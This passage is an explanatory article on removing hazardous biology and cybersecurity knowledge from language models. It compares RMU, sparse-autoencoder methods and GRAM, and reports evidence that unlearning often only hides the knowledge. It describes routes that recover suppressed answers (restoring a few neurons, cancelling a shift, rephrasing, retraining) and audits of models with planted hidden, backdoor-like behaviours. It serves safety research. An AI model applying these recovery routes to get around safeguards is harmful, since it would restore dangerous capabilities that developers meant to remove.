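| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr. None brought its biology score below 43.8%, and they lowered its score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, by between 7 and 17 points.

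Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. So its accuracy dropped on the more sensitive questions too.

The overall MMLU score changed little, but accuracy fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the retain set of Wikipedia articles, which contains little indication of which virology knowledge to keep. They had prepared retain sets on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retained text was very different from the hazardous text.

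They proposed releasing the unlearned model to the public and giving approved virologists and security professionals access to the original. This would reduce the harm to research, but a student who wanted to learn introductory virology would still get the weakened model.

### Early signs that RMU hides knowledge

Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether the knowledge remained after unlearning. They trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answer from the model's internal states, but the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

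Neither test rules out suppression. RMU scrambles the states that the classifiers read, so the classifiers could fail even if the weights still held every fact. Two prompts are also very few. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They did not count further training by an attacker as a threat to closed models, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before release. Open models do face this threat, because anyone can retrain them.

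### Turning down sparse autoencoder features

RMU moves the whole internal state. A sparse autoencoder allows a narrower change, because it describes that state as a sum of features:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the state **h** into feature activations **a**, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state by multiplying each feature's fixed vector by its activation and adding the results. A feature therefore contributes to the state the same way a neuron does, and a researcher can change one feature without changing the others.

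In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used autoencoder features to try to remove hazardous knowledge. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they set it to a negative value. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because it pushes the model's state in the opposite direction instead of just removing the feature's contribution. Changing several features at once could unlearn several topics, but the side effects were as large as RMU's or larger. They concluded that either the autoencoders or the interventions needed to improve.

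In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues made the intervention conditional. This version preserved safe knowledge better than both RMU and the earlier approach. But like the earlier approach, it acts only while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

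Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, made the change permanent. They first ran hazardous and harmless texts through the model and compared each feature's activity on the two, using two measures:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi_i(\text{hazardous}) - \phi_i(\text{harmless}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{A_i(\text{hazardous})}{A_i(\text{harmless}) + \epsilon}$$

Here φᵢ is the number of tokens on which feature *i* is active, *A*ᵢ is its total activation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ashuach and colleagues took the features with the largest difference and kept those whose ratio was also high. A feature for full stops would fail both tests because it is about equally active in both sets of texts.

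They then fine-tuned the model to make the selected features less active on hazardous text. Two other loss terms kept its internal states close to the original on harmless text and on 20 ordinary sentences about each subject. The table compares CRISP with RMU. "Related subjects" means high-school and college biology for the biology rows, and high-school and college computer science for the cybersecurity rows. Fluency is rated from 0 to 2 on text about the subject.

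| Model and method | WMDP (%) | Related subjects (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology, Llama-3.1-8B** | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| **Biology, Gemma-2-2B** | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |
| **Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B** | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 1.27 |
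| RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 0.68 |
| CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 1.14 |
| **Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B** | 33.9 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 1.05 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 0.64 |
| CRISP | 27.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 0.81 |

CRISP's advantage over RMU is clearest in biology, where Llama lost about 3 points on related subjects under CRISP and 9 under RMU. The two methods are closer in cybersecurity, where Llama lost more general knowledge under CRISP than under RMU. Gemma started only 9 points above guessing on the cybersecurity questions, so it had little knowledge to remove.

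Ashuach and colleagues also asked Llama to continue the harmless sentence "Viral replication requires host cells". It produced a string of words like "is being in is in" after RMU, but continued sensibly about viral proteins after CRISP, although its fluency score for biology had still fallen by more than a third.

The related subjects do not include virology, where RMU caused most of its damage in 2024. MMLU covers virology, but among so many subjects that a large loss there would barely change the overall score. It is therefore unclear how well CRISP preserves the knowledge closest to what it is meant to remove.

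Its features can also respond to unrelated subjects. In Gemma, one of the selected features was labeled as being about flowers and another as being about financial crises. The flower feature also responded to texts about viral replication, and the financial one to texts about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing such features could affect unrelated subjects, much as ablating a neuron with several meanings would.

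Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain elsewhere in the model, and they leave attempts to extract it to future work. CRISP trains the model to make certain features less active, and the model might do this partly by expressing the same information through other features. The multiple-choice scores cannot distinguish this from removal of the information.

### Answers that unlearned models still prefer

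In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for hidden knowledge more directly. They compared the neurons of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material with those of the original models. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The detailed figures below come from an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

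Shone and Dunlap scored the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in two ways. The usual test checks whether the model picks the right letter from A, B, C and D. The other test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, without the letters.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a model has learned to reply "A" to every question about hacking. It would score about 25% on the usual test, which looks like perfect unlearning, but it might still assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the other three.

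Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% when choosing letters. But 14 of the 23 ranked the text of the right answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

"Most" is stronger evidence than it may seem, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. Zephyr's 44% in the 2024 tests is a convenient example. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share *k* that it knows satisfies

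$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.44, \qquad k \approx 0.25$$

Out of 100 questions, the model would answer about 44 correctly, 25 from knowledge and 19 by guessing. If it guessed afresh on the second test, it would rank the right answer first on about 68% of those 44 questions if it had lost no knowledge, and on about 25% if it had lost all of it. On these assumptions, a model that is right on more than half of the 44 has kept most of its knowledge.

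This is only a rough guide. A right answer may also sound more plausible than the wrong ones, which would help a model that never learned it. Testing a model trained without any cybersecurity text would show how large this effect is.

The results for the other nine models are harder to interpret. If a model ranks the right answer first, it probably still has the knowledge, but if it ranks another answer first, the knowledge may only be better hidden. GUARD-IT, the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), is a good example. It checks whether a question resembles the material to be forgotten and, if so, rotates the model's internal state away from that material. Otherwise, it leaves that state unchanged.

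Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with an instruction to refuse, added to the same questions. They used a benchmark of invented authors and scored forgetting by the probability the model still assigned to the answers it was meant to forget. The refusal instruction scored only 0.13, because the right answers remained probable even though the model did not give them. GUARD-IT scored 0.68. A test based on probabilities would therefore detect the knowledge behind a refusal but might miss it under GUARD-IT, which leaves every weight unchanged. Turani and colleagues say that the forgotten content is still in the model.

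### How the models hide their answers

Each of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined has about 460,000 neurons, according to 凤凰网. In several of them, returning a few dozen neurons (roughly one in ten thousand) to their state before unlearning made the model rank some of the suppressed right answers first again.

The training suppressed the knowledge through those few dozen neurons, but they did not contain it. Restoring so few neurons brought the answers back, so the facts must have remained in the rest of the network.

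The comparison revealed two main forms of suppression. In one, cybersecurity text disrupts the model's internal computation, while other text does not. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The methods that looked most successful on the usual letter test worked this way.

The trigger-like pattern is close to what RMU's loss rewards, which is the model disturbing its activations only on hazardous text. The pattern also explains why a model can write nonsense about viruses and normal prose about everything else.

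With other methods, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers before the last layers suppress it. According to 凤凰网, this happened with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, SimNPO and TAR. Training had strengthened a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Their activations rose by a factor of 3 to 50, and up to several hundred in TAR.

A further experiment showed that the suppression can be simple. Unlearning tended to shift a model's internal state in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. Shone and Dunlap cancelled only this shift in models trained with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. This raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

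The recovered range is at least as high as the 68% in the rough calculation above, so these models may have lost very little hazardous knowledge. CUT was also the original name of the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, which trains a model to push its activations on hazardous text in a chosen direction. If this is the same CUT, it mostly added a shift that someone else could subtract.

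Hiding knowledge still has some value, because a user who can only type questions into a company's chat service cannot change neurons or cancel a shift. But users can rephrase their questions, and this often recovers the knowledge. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but varied questions and strategic prompts showed otherwise. The researchers and their colleagues at UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). This is the highest rate, not the average, so it doesn't show how badly unlearning usually fails.

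### Several routes to one fact

In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls an ordinary fact through several paths. They could trace these paths because the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. They tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them, removing the fact meant switching off between 44 and 273 neurons, according to the news site ifeng (凤凰网). The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they switched off more neurons, and the fact didn't depend on any single neuron.

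In one example, the model was asked who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. After Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved in recalling Gabriel García Márquez's name, the model answered Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the specific answer but apparently kept other information, such as the author's region and profession, and gave a name that fitted it.

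For hazardous knowledge, this kind of partial loss could be misleading. A multiple-choice test would mark "Borges" wrong, just like a random guess, even though the model had narrowed the answer to a few names. Someone looking for a dangerous technique might find a nearly correct answer useful. A legitimate user asking about safe storage of a chemical could also get a plausible answer about the wrong chemical.

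Retraining can also restore unlearned facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that can't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

Splitting the facts this way avoids the problem with the Van Gogh retraining test, in which the image generator might have learned the style again. Deeb and Roger measured recovery on facts that were not in the retraining data, so most of that knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

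### Consequences for concept neurons

These results weaken the case for ablating concept neurons, even without considering images. Text-only models already have several routes to the same fact. A neuron that responds to both a picture of a centrifuge and the word "centrifuge" might be on only one of those routes.

Judging by these numbers, removing a whole subject neuron by neuron would be very destructive. If each of WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions depended on one fact, and each fact needed its own 44 to 273 neurons, the total would be between about 87,000 and 542,000. The lower figure is almost a fifth of a model with 460,000 neurons, and the upper one is more than the whole model. Facts about the same subject surely share many neurons, which would reduce the total. But these shared neurons are also likely to be involved in harmless facts, so switching them off would do more collateral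 damage. The 18 test facts were not about hacking, and facts about hacking may need more or fewer neurons.

The two forms of suppression could also behave differently in a model that accepts images. If training ties the disruption to cybersecurity text, a screenshot or diagram might not trigger it, and the model would then answer as it did before unlearning. Suppression near the output is more likely to work for both images and text, as CAUSE did with facts about invented people. Nobody has tested either prediction on hazardous knowledge.

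Neurons look more promising for checking unlearning than for carrying it out. A developer could compare each neuron before and after an intervention to see whether the method removed the knowledge or only suppressed it, which a low test score cannot show. If the neurons that promote the right answer are still active and a few others have become much stronger, the method has probably only suppressed the knowledge.

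Shone and Dunlap tested this use of neurons in a related task, with Claude Opus 5.5 as an auditor. It examined 68 small modifications to language models, of which 58 caused a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean, without knowing what the training had been. 凤凰网 gives the share of audits of the 58 altered models in which it identified the behaviour:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits (%) |
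|---|---|
| The model's answers only | 40 |
| Answers, and the direction in which fine-tuning had changed the model most | 61 |
| Both of these, and readings from neurons | 75 |

One model had learned to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's answers. The auditor still identified it from the neuron readings in all three attempts.

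The audit is a limited guide to hazardous knowledge. The models were hiding behaviours, and knowledge of a technical procedure could be harder to recognise from neurons. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, also graded the audits, using descriptions of what each audited model had learned. A quarter of the audits failed. An auditor that finds no trace of a dangerous technique may have overlooked the relevant neurons, so the result would not establish that the knowledge is gone.

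### Confining knowledge during training

All of these methods start with a trained model in which hazardous and ordinary knowledge already share neurons. Developers could instead control where the model stores hazardous knowledge during the original training, or leave that knowledge out.

The simplest approach is data filtering, in which developers remove hazardous documents before training. Anthropic has tried this with information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer advanced virology knowledge only to a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train two models.

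Anthropic later showed that a training technique called selective gradient masking can instead confine dual-use knowledge to a removable part of a model's weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a successor, GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge. The model learns from general text in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, it can use all its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module's weights change.

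After training, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it in place for trusted users. With four categories, each kept or deleted, a single training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Unlike in the concept-neuron experiments, the developer decides in advance which neurons will hold the knowledge and does not have to find them afterwards.

Tests of GRAM used a mix of web text, code and scientific papers. The four categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised dual-use code, a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering the data would have, and did not reduce general performance.

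They also retrained the models on a small amount of hazardous data to test whether the knowledge would return. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, while a model that instead underwent unlearning after training recovered the knowledge easily. Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM did about as well as filtering at every size, and the relative effort needed to get around it rose with size.

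These are early results. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or complete tasks, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. Developers would have to retrain existing models from scratch to apply it. To extend it to images, they would also have to sort pictures into the right categories, which could be difficult when the same photograph of a laboratory might illustrate a safety manual or a weapons guide. Anthropic adds that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly.
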